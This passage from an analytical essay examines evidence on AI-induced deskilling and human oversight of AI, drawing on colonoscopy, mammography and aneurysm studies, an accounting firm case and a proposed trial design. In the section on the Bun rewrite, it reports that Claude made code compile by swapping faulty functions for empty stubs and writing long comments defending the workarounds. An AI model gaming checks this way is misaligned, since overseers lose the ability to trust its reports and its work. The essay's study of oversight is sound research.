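The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied little on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Doctors who largely ignore an assistant have little reason to get worse when it is removed, so the result may be better evidence about doctors who resist AI than about those who depend on it.

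### AI-free days and full removal

If using AI erodes skills, more use should erode them more. The comparison between Poland and Norway doesn't fit this, because performance fell more in Poland. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with CADe before they lost access to it. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 in the analysis, plus some of the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers excluded.

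One possible explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors worked without AI in between days of working with it, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. The effect might therefore fade once the AI is gone for good. Habits formed on AI days would carry over into the next day without it, similar to the drop that Liu and colleagues saw when their sidebar was removed.

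A temporary effect could easily go unnoticed in Norway. The experienced doctors averaged about 174 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed. If their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points for the first 20 and then recovered, the average over the whole phase would be only about 0.7 points lower, which is too small a difference to detect with six doctors.

The Japanese study counts against this explanation, because its doctors also worked both with and without CADe for three years, and the researchers saw no decline. Perhaps the doctors had got used to switching, or perhaps they were unusually aware of the software's limits because their hospital helps develop it. Alternatively, the decline in the Polish study may have had little to do with AI. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test the same doctors on AI-free days and again after AI was removed entirely, and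 none of the three studies did both.

If the effect is temporary, a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month would perform worse for a few days, while one that switches the system on and off might have a continuing problem. If the effect is skill decay, the month-long breakdown would be more serious than the switching.

### Doctors who trained with the software

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies that each did after training. The AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others, and found sessile lesions in 12.5 per cent of patients, compared with 7.1 per cent. This is the opposite of what might be expected if trainees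 who use AI miss out on learning to search for themselves, which could make them the group that suffers most.

The AI-trained doctors also appeared to take almost a minute longer to withdraw the colonoscope, although the times were missing for 38 per cent of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more carefully because of frequent alerts, including false ones. The trainees also had supervisors and, like the customer-service agents, had to act on the software's suggestions themselves, by checking each alert against what they could see.

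But the study is smaller than its 6,000 patients suggest, because only six doctors took part. They were not randomly assigned to their training, and they had several different mentors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, chance alone would produce that result in one of every 20 such comparisons. The paper's interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, reflects the number of patients but largely leaves out the uncertainty from having so few doctors.

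The results for less experienced doctors in Norway are more mixed. CADe raised their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had it. After its removal the rate was 36.3 per cent, but this figure was pushed up because three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, almost none of the improvement over the starting rate remained. That estimate is imprecise, and it doesn't adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found fewer polyps. Both changes would tend to raise the detection rate.

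"No change" is also harder to interpret in a trainee than in an expert. These doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and one might expect them to have improved in that time. If they would have improved without AI, they missed some learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, which would make a flat result unremarkable. A group of similar trainees without CADe could have shown which explanation was right.

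### Classifying polyps and searching for them

Software can also help doctors judge what kind of polyp they have found. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 endoscopists' classifications of 2,855 polyps, made by eye with or without such software, against the laboratory's. Over about four and a half years, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4 per cent a month when doctors used the software. Without it, they rose by 1.1 per cent a month, which was not statistically significant.

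Oleksiw and colleagues conclude that the software may help doctors to improve. The doctors' assisted diagnoses improved, but a lasting gain in their own skill should appear in their unassisted diagnoses. They may instead have learned when to trust the software, which is useful for oversight but is a different skill. Twelve of the 30 endoscopists never used the software, so some of the unassisted diagnoses came from people who could not have learned from it. A better test would compare the other 18 endoscopists' unassisted diagnoses before and after they started using it. The study found no sign of deskilling, but its design could not have isolated it.

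Researchers have some evidence about how AI changes the way doctors search for polyps. According to Zhou, Troya and colleagues (2022) tracked people's eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos and found that their gaze travelled a shorter distance when CADe was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that participants also mistook normal lining for polyps more often. They infer that users wait for the software's marks instead of searching the whole picture.

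Reduced eye movement could plausibly explain the Polish result, but the experiment measured gaze while the AI was running. Looking around less might be sensible when software is also checking the image, and the effect might end when the software is switched off. Researchers could test this much sooner than they could measure any loss of skill, by tracking regular users' eyes on AI-free days. If their gaze still travelled less than it had before they began using AI, the habit would have carried over. If it had returned to normal, reduced searching would be a poor explanation for any fall in detection on those days.

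There is even less evidence from other branches of medicine. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support, but this again concerns a change in behaviour more than a lasting loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI and found only the Polish study, although the Japanese and Norwegian results had already appeared. The review found no comparable before-and-after study of unassisted performance among radiologists, who also search images with the help of AI.

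## Whether unassisted skill predicts the detection of AI errors

The colonoscopy studies measured what doctors find with the software off. A doctor who oversees the software works with it on, and has to spot the growths it misses and dismiss the marks it puts in the wrong place. Skill at the underlying job should help, but an overseer also has to pay attention, know roughly when the system tends to fail, and have the time and authority to overrule it. Noticing a fault isn't always enough. Pilots in the 747 simulator spotted nearly every bad instrument and still mishandled many of them.

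Researchers can study how closely unassisted skill correlates with oversight by planting errors in the AI's advice and, ideally, testing the same people with and without that advice.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but really from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

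| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tracked only assisted accuracy would therefore not have known which of its radiologists could cope with wrong suggestions.

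The radiologists saw AI suggestions throughout the experiment, so there is no unassisted score to compare with their error detection, and years of experience must serve as a proxy for skill. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The problem is not limited to AI, since the same review cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

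A small mammography study from the same year, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience reading mammograms.

### Reading the same scans twice

*Augmentation or erosion?* provides more direct evidence, because the ten breast-screening readers in its experiment, all from Britain's National Health Service, each read the same 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

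These readers showed the skill on the same images in the other session, so a test with the AI off would have given them a fairly good score and revealed nothing about the problem. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a real clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied false alarms instead. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists rated these harmless spots as certainly clear.

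| Radiologists (three per group) | Real aneurysms found without AI | Harmless spots cleared without AI | Harmless spots cleared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 69% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 97% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 94% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, all three groups did about equally well on the harmless spots, so that result would not have predicted that the trainees would accept the false alarms and the neuroradiologists would not. The groups' unassisted ability to find real aneurysms was a better predictor, because the trainees were clearly the weakest at it. Whether unassisted skill predicts error detection can therefore depend on which skill researchers test, even within one study. With three radiologists per group, though, one unusual person could account for much of the pattern.

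The AI also helped the trainees find every real aneurysm. Kim and colleagues had shown everyone five correct AI findings beforehand to build trust, which may have made the false alarms more persuasive. They estimate that in ordinary practice, where few patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of such a system's alarms would be real. Radiologists who learned this from experience might become more sceptical.

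Two of the radiologists said they might order a follow-up for an AI finding they didn't believe, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. A radiologist with the skill to recognise an AI error may therefore recognise it and still let it affect the patient's care.

### What expertise protects against

Most of the evidence suggests that experts are harder to mislead. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, cites studies in which experts, and people more confident in their own ability, followed wrong advice less often. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students diagnosed ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. The students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow it when it was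 wrong and to reject it when it was right. The experienced physicians were better at telling good advice from bad, not just less willing to take advice.

But experts can also reject help they need. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Doctors disregarded correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to start with the right diagnosis, see the AI agree with it, and then change to a wrong one. The reason is unclear, and the difference only just reached statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

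Agreeing with a wrong AI isn't always a sign of overreliance, because people can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* therefore checked how often physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnoses without seeing its suggestions. Physicians who could see the suggestions may have agreed more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who tends to get the same cases wrong as the AI will be a poor check on it, even if they never defer to it.

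### How much of the skill survives bad advice

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) comes closest to quantifying how unassisted skill relates to the detection of AI errors. It analyses how people's own answers changed after they saw misleading AI advice. It covers two groups: non-experts who answered questions about art and professionals who answered questions about dermatology.

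| On questions where the AI was wrong | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after the advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Share of correct first answers kept | 66.6% | 85.1% |

The two groups started with the same accuracy and ended about 10 points apart. Multiplying the first row by the last gives 34.1 per cent for art and 43.4 per cent for dermatology, which is almost exactly how they ended. In this experiment, then,

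$$\text{accuracy when the AI is wrong} \approx \text{unassisted accuracy} \times \text{share of correct answers kept}$$

A test with the AI off measures people's unassisted accuracy, but not how often they keep their correct answers when the AI is wrong. Suppose the professionals' unassisted accuracy fell by 6 points, to 45 per cent, and they still kept 85 per cent of their correct answers. They would then be right on about 38 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong. If their accuracy stayed at 51 per cent but they kept only two-thirds of their correct answers, like the people in the art task, they would be right on about 34 per cent. The second change would harm oversight more, but a test of unassisted skill would not detect it.

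The formula also implies that people rarely correct an AI on a question they would have got wrong themselves. That may be too pessimistic for other kinds of work, because recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Without help, these people did worse than the AI on every requirement, but they caught most of its mistakes when they could see its output.

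Good oversight requires accepting the AI's correct answers as well as rejecting its wrong ones. When the dermatology professionals started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10 per cent of the time. In the art task, people who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice, with a correlation of −0.42. Someone who always ignores the AI could therefore get the highest score on a test that contains only planted errors.

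### Twenty minutes to complacency

Some oversight failures develop within a single session. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people with no pilot training did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. People caught the failures well when watching the engines was their only task, so they evidently had the skill to do it.

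Psychologists call this complacency, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Short experiments can study complacency fairly realistically, because a lapse of attention can begin and cause harm within an hour, whereas skill decay takes months and experimenters have to infer it from indirect evidence. But short experiments can't show whether complacency worsens over years of use.

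An AI system that makes the same few errors month after month may be the hardest kind to supervise, and people may not adjust quickly enough when a system suddenly gets worse. In one test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, people's performance fell sharply when the AI's quality dropped, and then only partly recovered.

People may keep using a system even when they know it is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback on their answers rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Participants who got no feedback relied on good and bad assistants alike. Many professionals also lack prompt feedback. A doctor, for example, may not learn for years that an AI-assisted reading was wrong.

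### An accounting firm without its software

Two papers on a Finnish accounting firm follow the problem over a much longer period. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, under the name AccComp, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews.

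Some of AccComp's accountants kept records of their clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These assets lose value on paper every year, and a company can record that loss differently in its accounts and its tax return. Accountants have to track the difference, which becomes very hard to trace if it builds up for years without adjustment. The official rules offer little practical guidance, so people mostly learn the work by doing it.

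The firm bought a program that did nearly all of this automatically. An accountant entered an asset's price and how it should lose value, and the program did the calculations and produced a form that looked just like the tax office's own. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. According to the earlier paper, the firm used the program for more than a decade, but the later one dates its introduction to 2008, which means only seven years of use.

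During those years, the program seemed to make no mistakes and the tax office had few questions, so the accountants gradually stopped checking reports for which they were legally responsible. One of them pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office without much thought. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. One accountant stopped paying attention during training on new tax rules because the program would apply them anyway.

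The accountants' managers did consider skills at first. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the rest of the team, so the team's expertise came to depend heavily on that person. They encouraged the others to attend training but didn't require it, and they never assessed anyone's skills. The team was getting more done and nobody was complaining, so there was no obvious reason to spend more time on a task the program already handled.

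In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. They didn't realise how much the old program did, and the accountants couldn't tell them because they no longer knew all the steps themselves. The new system left out a function that one accountant remembered people calling a "luxury feature", but which turned out to allocate the differences between the accounts and the tax return. The accountant who had been responsible for training the others left soon afterwards.

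Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had made the allocations, and one accountant recalled that the team took a year to notice. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the figures. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the old program's report.

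The team then relearned the work by reconstructing the program's logic from old client records, studying the tax rules, working through difficult cases together and writing manuals for one another. This time the managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

In their later paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two loops. In the first, relying on the program made the accountants complacent, so they engaged less with the work and lost skill. This made the work harder and the program more attractive. In the second, the time the program saved also made the managers complacent, so they did less to maintain the accountants' skills. The first loop resembles the one that Liu and colleagues proposed for chatbots, but the second would not appear in an experiment on individuals.

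The case also shows how lost knowledge can directly damage error detection. The accountants overlooked a mistake in the firm's own work, the missing allocations, because they didn't know that anyone had to make them, so paying closer attention would hardly have helped. The cause was partly skill decay and partly missed learning, since one of the accountants interviewed for the earlier paper had never done the work by hand before the program arrived.

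The accountants' case is better evidence about losing a reliable system than about overseeing an AI that makes mistakes. The old program apparently made no errors for them to catch, and their difficulties began when it was gone.

A single case like this can show that such a loss is possible and suggest how it came about, but not how common the problem is or how quickly skills fade. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the program's use, and the researchers reconstructed events mainly from interviews. Only four of the employees they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. They also found the loss by chance, while studying automation more generally at a firm already struggling with the change, and might never have heard about a firm whose accountants had coped well.

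### A million lines of code in 11 days

In the medical experiments, a person looks at the same image as the AI and judges one case at a time. Engineers who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves, may never look at most of the output. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak.

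The change added about a million lines. To read them all in those 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 127 lines a minute for 12 hours a day. He read many of them, but mostly he supervised the process. He first worked out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. After that, whenever one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. Bun also had existing tests, with more than a million checks, that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in.

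Sumner often contributed by noticing that the agents were going about the work in the wrong way. At one stage, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude got rid of the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and it began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies of Claude would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

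The new version passed all the tests before Sumner merged it into the main project, but the translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the new version in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that it was already running on millions of devices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not neutral, but he describes several false starts and explains some of the faults in detail.

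Results from polyp markers and chat sidebars are a poor guide to how well someone would check a large piece of finished work. An endoscopist can check a mark on the screen by looking at it, but checking a large piece of work can take much the same reasoning as doing it, unless somebody has already built a good test. The fraction experiments measured whether people could solve problems alone, which may not predict whether they can spot errors. Sumner could have been slow at writing Rust by hand and still have recognised that an empty function was a cheat. But recognising it probably took a good deal of programming knowledge, so general skill may matter a lot even if speed at the original task doesn't.

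The finding that breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing may be more relevant. An engineer who sees every test pass could similarly conclude that there is nothing left to find. One of the 19 faults appeared only in the release version of Bun, so tests run only on the version that developers use for finding bugs would not have caught it. This doesn't show that engineers look less carefully once the tests have passed, but researchers could study that by planting faults that the tests don't cover.

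The accounting firm is a closer comparison, because people there also handed over a whole process and saw mainly the finished product. The big difference is that Sumner knew Bun from having built it before language models could help, like Bainbridge's first generation of plant supervisors, who had learned to run the process by hand. His success is therefore weak evidence about an engineer who has only ever supervised agents. Such an engineer might not know that a step was missing, just as AccComp's accountants did not.

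## What a study must show to support a claim about lost oversight

The argument from short experiments to lost oversight begins with a modest claim and ends with a very strong one. There are three more in between, and a study can be excellent evidence for one of the five while having no bearing on the next:

1. People do worse unassisted just after they lose the AI.
2. They still do worse after a washout.
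3. Professionals have lost a skill they had already mastered.
4. The loss makes them worse at noticing or correcting the AI's errors.
5. An organisation can no longer oversee its AI.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Participants | Task | AI exposure | Comparison group | Outcome | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate drop | Anyone who can do the task | The kind of problem the AI helped with | One session | People randomly assigned to work without AI | Unassisted score | Minutes |
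| 2. Lasting drop | Anyone who can do the task | The kind of problem the AI helped with | One session or more | People randomly assigned to work without AI, with equal practice | Unassisted score, compared with an earlier one | A day or more, with no AI in between |
| 3. Lost skill | Professionals who mastered the skill before using AI | Their real work or a close simulation | Months of ordinary use | Similar professionals without AI over the same months | Fall from their own earlier level | Weeks |
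| 4. Worse error detection | Professionals who mastered the skill before using AI | Supervising the AI when researchers know which outputs are wrong | Months of ordinary use | Similar professionals new to the AI | Errors caught and corrected, correct outputs rejected, and unassisted skill | Weeks for unassisted skill, none for error detection |
| 5. Lost oversight | Whole teams, including managers | Catching and containing failures, real or staged | Years | Similar organisations, or the same one earlier | Harmful errors that get through, time taken to notice them, ability to carry on without the AI | None, since real failures give no warning |

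The second claim requires equal practice, because otherwise a lasting gap may only be missed learning.

To support the third claim, researchers need both a measurement from before the AI arrived and a comparison group that never had it. The Polish colonoscopy study had only the earlier measurement, and the 747 study had neither.

The fourth claim is harder to support, because people can miss AI errors through inattention without losing any skill. Researchers therefore have to measure skill and error detection in the same people, and check whether those who lost the most skill also miss the most errors. Better still, they could retrain a randomly chosen half of the people whose skill declined. If error detection recovered along with the skill, lost skill would be a likely cause of the missed errors.

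Counting how often staff override the AI is much cheaper, and many hospitals could do it, but the count can't support the fourth claim. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, a rate near zero may mean that doctors accept everything uncritically, or that the system is accurate and the cases are easy. A high rate may mean that doctors are tired of alerts.

An organisation can lose oversight while everyone keeps their skills, as when code reviewers run out of time. It can also keep oversight while individuals get worse, if second readers or automatic tests catch what they miss. Testing people one at a time is therefore not enough to support the fifth claim. Researchers need to test how the organisation copes with a failure, for example by switching the AI system off for a day or planting faults in its output. To attribute a bad result to lost skill, they would also need evidence for the fourth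 claim.

### Where the existing evidence stands

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls a finding "demonstrated" if at least one randomised or prospective study with a suitable comparison supports it. A finding that rests on a single study, or on a design open to other explanations, is only a "signal", and the Polish fall in detection is one. The table below similarly uses "tentatively" where a serious rival explanation remains.

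Its row on students' records includes *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Because nobody assigned the students to use AI, the analysis relied on differences in how easily AI could do each problem and whether anyone was supervising.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
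| Experiments lasting minutes | Claim 1 | No delayed test |
| Trials with students and chess players | Claim 2, for missed learning only | Participants were still learning, and practice was unequal |
| Students' records before and after ChatGPT | Claim 2, tentatively, for missed learning only | No random assignment |
| Research on skill retention | None about AI, but shows that established skills can fade | People mostly stopped the task altogether |
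| Working airline pilots | Claim 3, tentatively, for navigating without a computer | No measurement from before automation |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Claim 1, tentatively, in experts | No washout and no clinics without AI |
| Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies | None | Found no loss but could have missed one |
| Scan-reading experiments with AI errors | None, because readers missed errors without having lost skill | No measurement of skill over time |
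| Finnish accounting firm | Claim 5, in one organisation | Researchers relied on interviews, and the trouble followed the software's removal |

None of this evidence supports the fourth claim as stated, although the accounting firm lost oversight partly because of lost knowledge.

### When a short experiment is informative

Short experiments don't have to stay at the bottom of this table. One could be a useful guide to a profession if it met four conditions:

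- It tests a mechanism that researchers know operates in the target job.
- Its participants have the relevant skill.
- It includes a delayed test.
- Field data have matched its result at least once.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't yet meet any of these conditions for radiologists or endoscopists, but they weren't designed to model those jobs.

If eye-tracking showed that regular CADe users still searched less of the picture on days without AI, that would establish that the mechanism operates in clinical work. Researchers could then have other experienced endoscopists review an hour of recorded colonoscopies with CADe, and test them without it the same day and a week later to see whether their gaze narrowed and they missed more polyps. If both happened, and detection had also fallen in clinics where gaze had narrowed, the short experiment's results would match those from the field.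 Manufacturers could then use the experiment to compare designs within weeks, including software that waits a few seconds before marking a polyp.

One match is a low bar, but it would still be more than the short AI experiments have now.

Researchers can test busy professionals after a delay. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians*, a randomised trial, 41.2 per cent of the participants who had succeeded with a language model completed a new project without one after a two-week washout. This figure alone can't show that anyone lost a skill, because the trial was about helping physicians overcome technical barriers in AI research, and many may never have been able to do such a project alone.

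### Reporting the largest loss the data allow

When a study finds no significant loss, the researchers should report the largest loss consistent with their data and compare it with the smallest loss that would matter. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no deskilling" comes from a large study that rules out a 1-point fall or a small one that couldn't have detected a 10-point fall.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study shows how to apply this rule. The lower end of Pedersen and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp was 0.76 times the original odds. The original rate of 28.3 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76 gives 0.300, which is a rate of about 23 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a fall as large as about 5 percentage points.

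The study's planned size was also small for this question. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase for each experience group, to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result (80 per cent power) if there was a real rise from 30 to 35 per cent. By the usual formula, that takes about 1,370 per phase, and 688 gave each group only about a 50 per cent chance. They later enlarged the study, and experienced doctors did about 1,070 colonoscopies per phase, which raised that group's chance to about 70 per cent.

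*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two results that are easier to interpret. In a trial with 50 physicians, diagnostic reasoning scores were 2 points higher with access to GPT-4, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. According to the review, this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and is "not evidence of equivalence". The second result comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which enrolled 105,934 women and was designed to check for harm, including cancers that appear between screenings. The rate of these cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so an increase of more than 18 per cent is unlikely.

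Researchers should choose the smallest loss that matters before they see the results. For the adenoma detection rate, that threshold depends on how many cancers a fall would cause. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, cite an estimate that each 1-point rise is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of interval cancer. If the relation also holds in reverse, a 3-point fall would raise that risk by roughly 10 per cent.

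But *Improving Colonoscopy Quality in the National VA Healthcare System* (Gawron, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker relation for a different outcome. Among US veterans, a 5 per cent increase in the detection rate was associated with 4 per cent fewer fatal cancers after a normal colonoscopy. A threshold of 3 points is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one.

### A decisive trial

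Colonoscopy suits a decisive trial because many clinics already count what doctors find and can turn the detection software (CADe) off. Researchers would start with clinics that don't yet have CADe and choose at random which ones get it now and which wait two years. They would then randomly assign endoscopists at the clinics that get it now to do none, a fifth or half of their colonoscopies without it, and log every use of CADe. The waiting clinics would form a fourth group.

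The shares of colonoscopies done without AI are realistic. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the Veterans Health Administration's CADe trial, about three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The trial didn't record whether the software was on in any given colonoscopy, so its researchers couldn't relate a doctor's results to actual use.

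The unexposed doctors have to work in separate clinics, because the Polish team suspected that AI exposure had affected the unassisted groups in earlier trials.

Every doctor would take a two-part test before the software arrives, at month 0, and again at 3, 12 and 24 months. They would first perform several ordinary colonoscopies with the software off. They would then watch recorded colonoscopies with the software on, after researchers have deleted some of its correct marks and added false ones. Researchers must alter the marks only in recordings, because deleting a correct mark during a real examination could cause a doctor to miss a growth.

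Planted errors should also be fairly rare, or doctors will become more suspicious than they are at work. If 5 per cent of the clips contain an error, a doctor has to watch 400 clips to encounter 20 errors. At 30 seconds a clip, that takes more than three hours, so the researchers would have to spread the clips over several sessions.

At 24 months, the software would stay off for a second month. The results would then distinguish several possibilities:

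- If doctors who always use CADe do worse in the first month without it but recover in the second, the effect is temporary.
- If they remain worse than the unexposed doctors and below their own starting level, they have probably lost skill. A smaller loss among those with more AI-free work would strengthen the case.
- If their unassisted detection holds up but they miss more planted errors, the problem is more likely to be attention or trust.
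- If they lose unassisted skill but catch as many planted errors as before, the third claim is true and the fourth looks doubtful, at least for this job.

Testing could also change how well the doctors perform. Gawron and colleagues cite a study in which 74.5 per cent of endoscopists raised their detection rate when they received annual feedback on it. All four groups should therefore get the same feedback, or none until the end. Repeated tests could also give heavy AI users extra practice without AI. Testing different doctors on each date would avoid this, but it would require many more doctors.

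### How many colonoscopies it needs

Suppose that the unexposed group finds adenomas in 28 per cent of patients, and the researchers want 80 per cent power to detect a fall to 25 per cent. The usual formula for the number of colonoscopies in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.28 \times 0.72 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.28 - 0.25)^2} \approx 3{,}390$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent standard of significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The difference is squared, so the number needed rises quickly as the loss gets smaller. Detecting a fall of 6 points, as in Poland, takes about 810 colonoscopies per group, but detecting a 1-point fall takes about 31,000. The number also depends on the starting rate, which ranged from 16 to 61 per cent without CADe in the five trials that Altal and colleagues reviewed. Detecting a 3-point fall would take about 2,160 colonoscopies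 per group at the lowest of these rates and 4,200 at the highest.

Ruling out a loss takes about as many colonoscopies as detecting one. If AI has no effect, the trial needs roughly 3,510 colonoscopies per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that any fall is smaller than 3 points.

These figures treat every colonoscopy as independent, but some doctors find more than others, so a doctor's hundredth colonoscopy adds less information than the first colonoscopy of a new doctor. If each doctor does *m* colonoscopies and the correlation between results from the same doctor is ρ, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many colonoscopies. With 100 colonoscopies per doctor and a correlation of 0.02, it needs 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times as many.

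The table shows the totals for one test. The last column uses a pace of 59 colonoscopies per doctor per quarter, which Gawron and colleagues expected in the Veterans network.

| Colonoscopies per doctor | Multiplier | Colonoscopies per group | Doctors per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.98 | 10,100 | 101 | 5 months |
| 50 | 1.98 | 6,710 | 134 | 2½ months |
| 20 | 1.38 | 4,680 | 234 | 1 month |

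Testing each doctor on 100 colonoscopies is impractical for this trial, because a test that began at month 3 would last until month 8, and the doctors would be working without AI all that time. Tests of 20 colonoscopies are more practical, but the four groups would need about 940 doctors in total. A year of records from before the trial would show which doctors started out better, and could at best reduce that number to roughly 710.

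The correlation could easily be higher than 0.02. Gawron and colleagues assumed about 0.03, which would make the multiplier about four with 100 colonoscopies per doctor. The six experienced Norwegian doctors had starting rates from 12 to 37 per cent, which implies a correlation of around 0.05 and a multiplier of about six, though six doctors are too few for a precise estimate. Doctors in the same clinic may also have similar rates, which would raise the multiplier further.

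A trial of this size is possible. The Veterans trial compared 269 endoscopists who had CADe with 547 who did not, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Gawron and colleagues designed another trial in the same network to test regular feedback for doctors. Sites joined in six waves, one each quarter, in random order. They expected 93 per cent power to detect a rise of 1 point, using records the hospitals already kept. Clinics could also adopt CADe in waves, but on that schedule the last would start only 15 months after the first, which is too short a gap for a 24-month comparison.

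### Patients who go without the software

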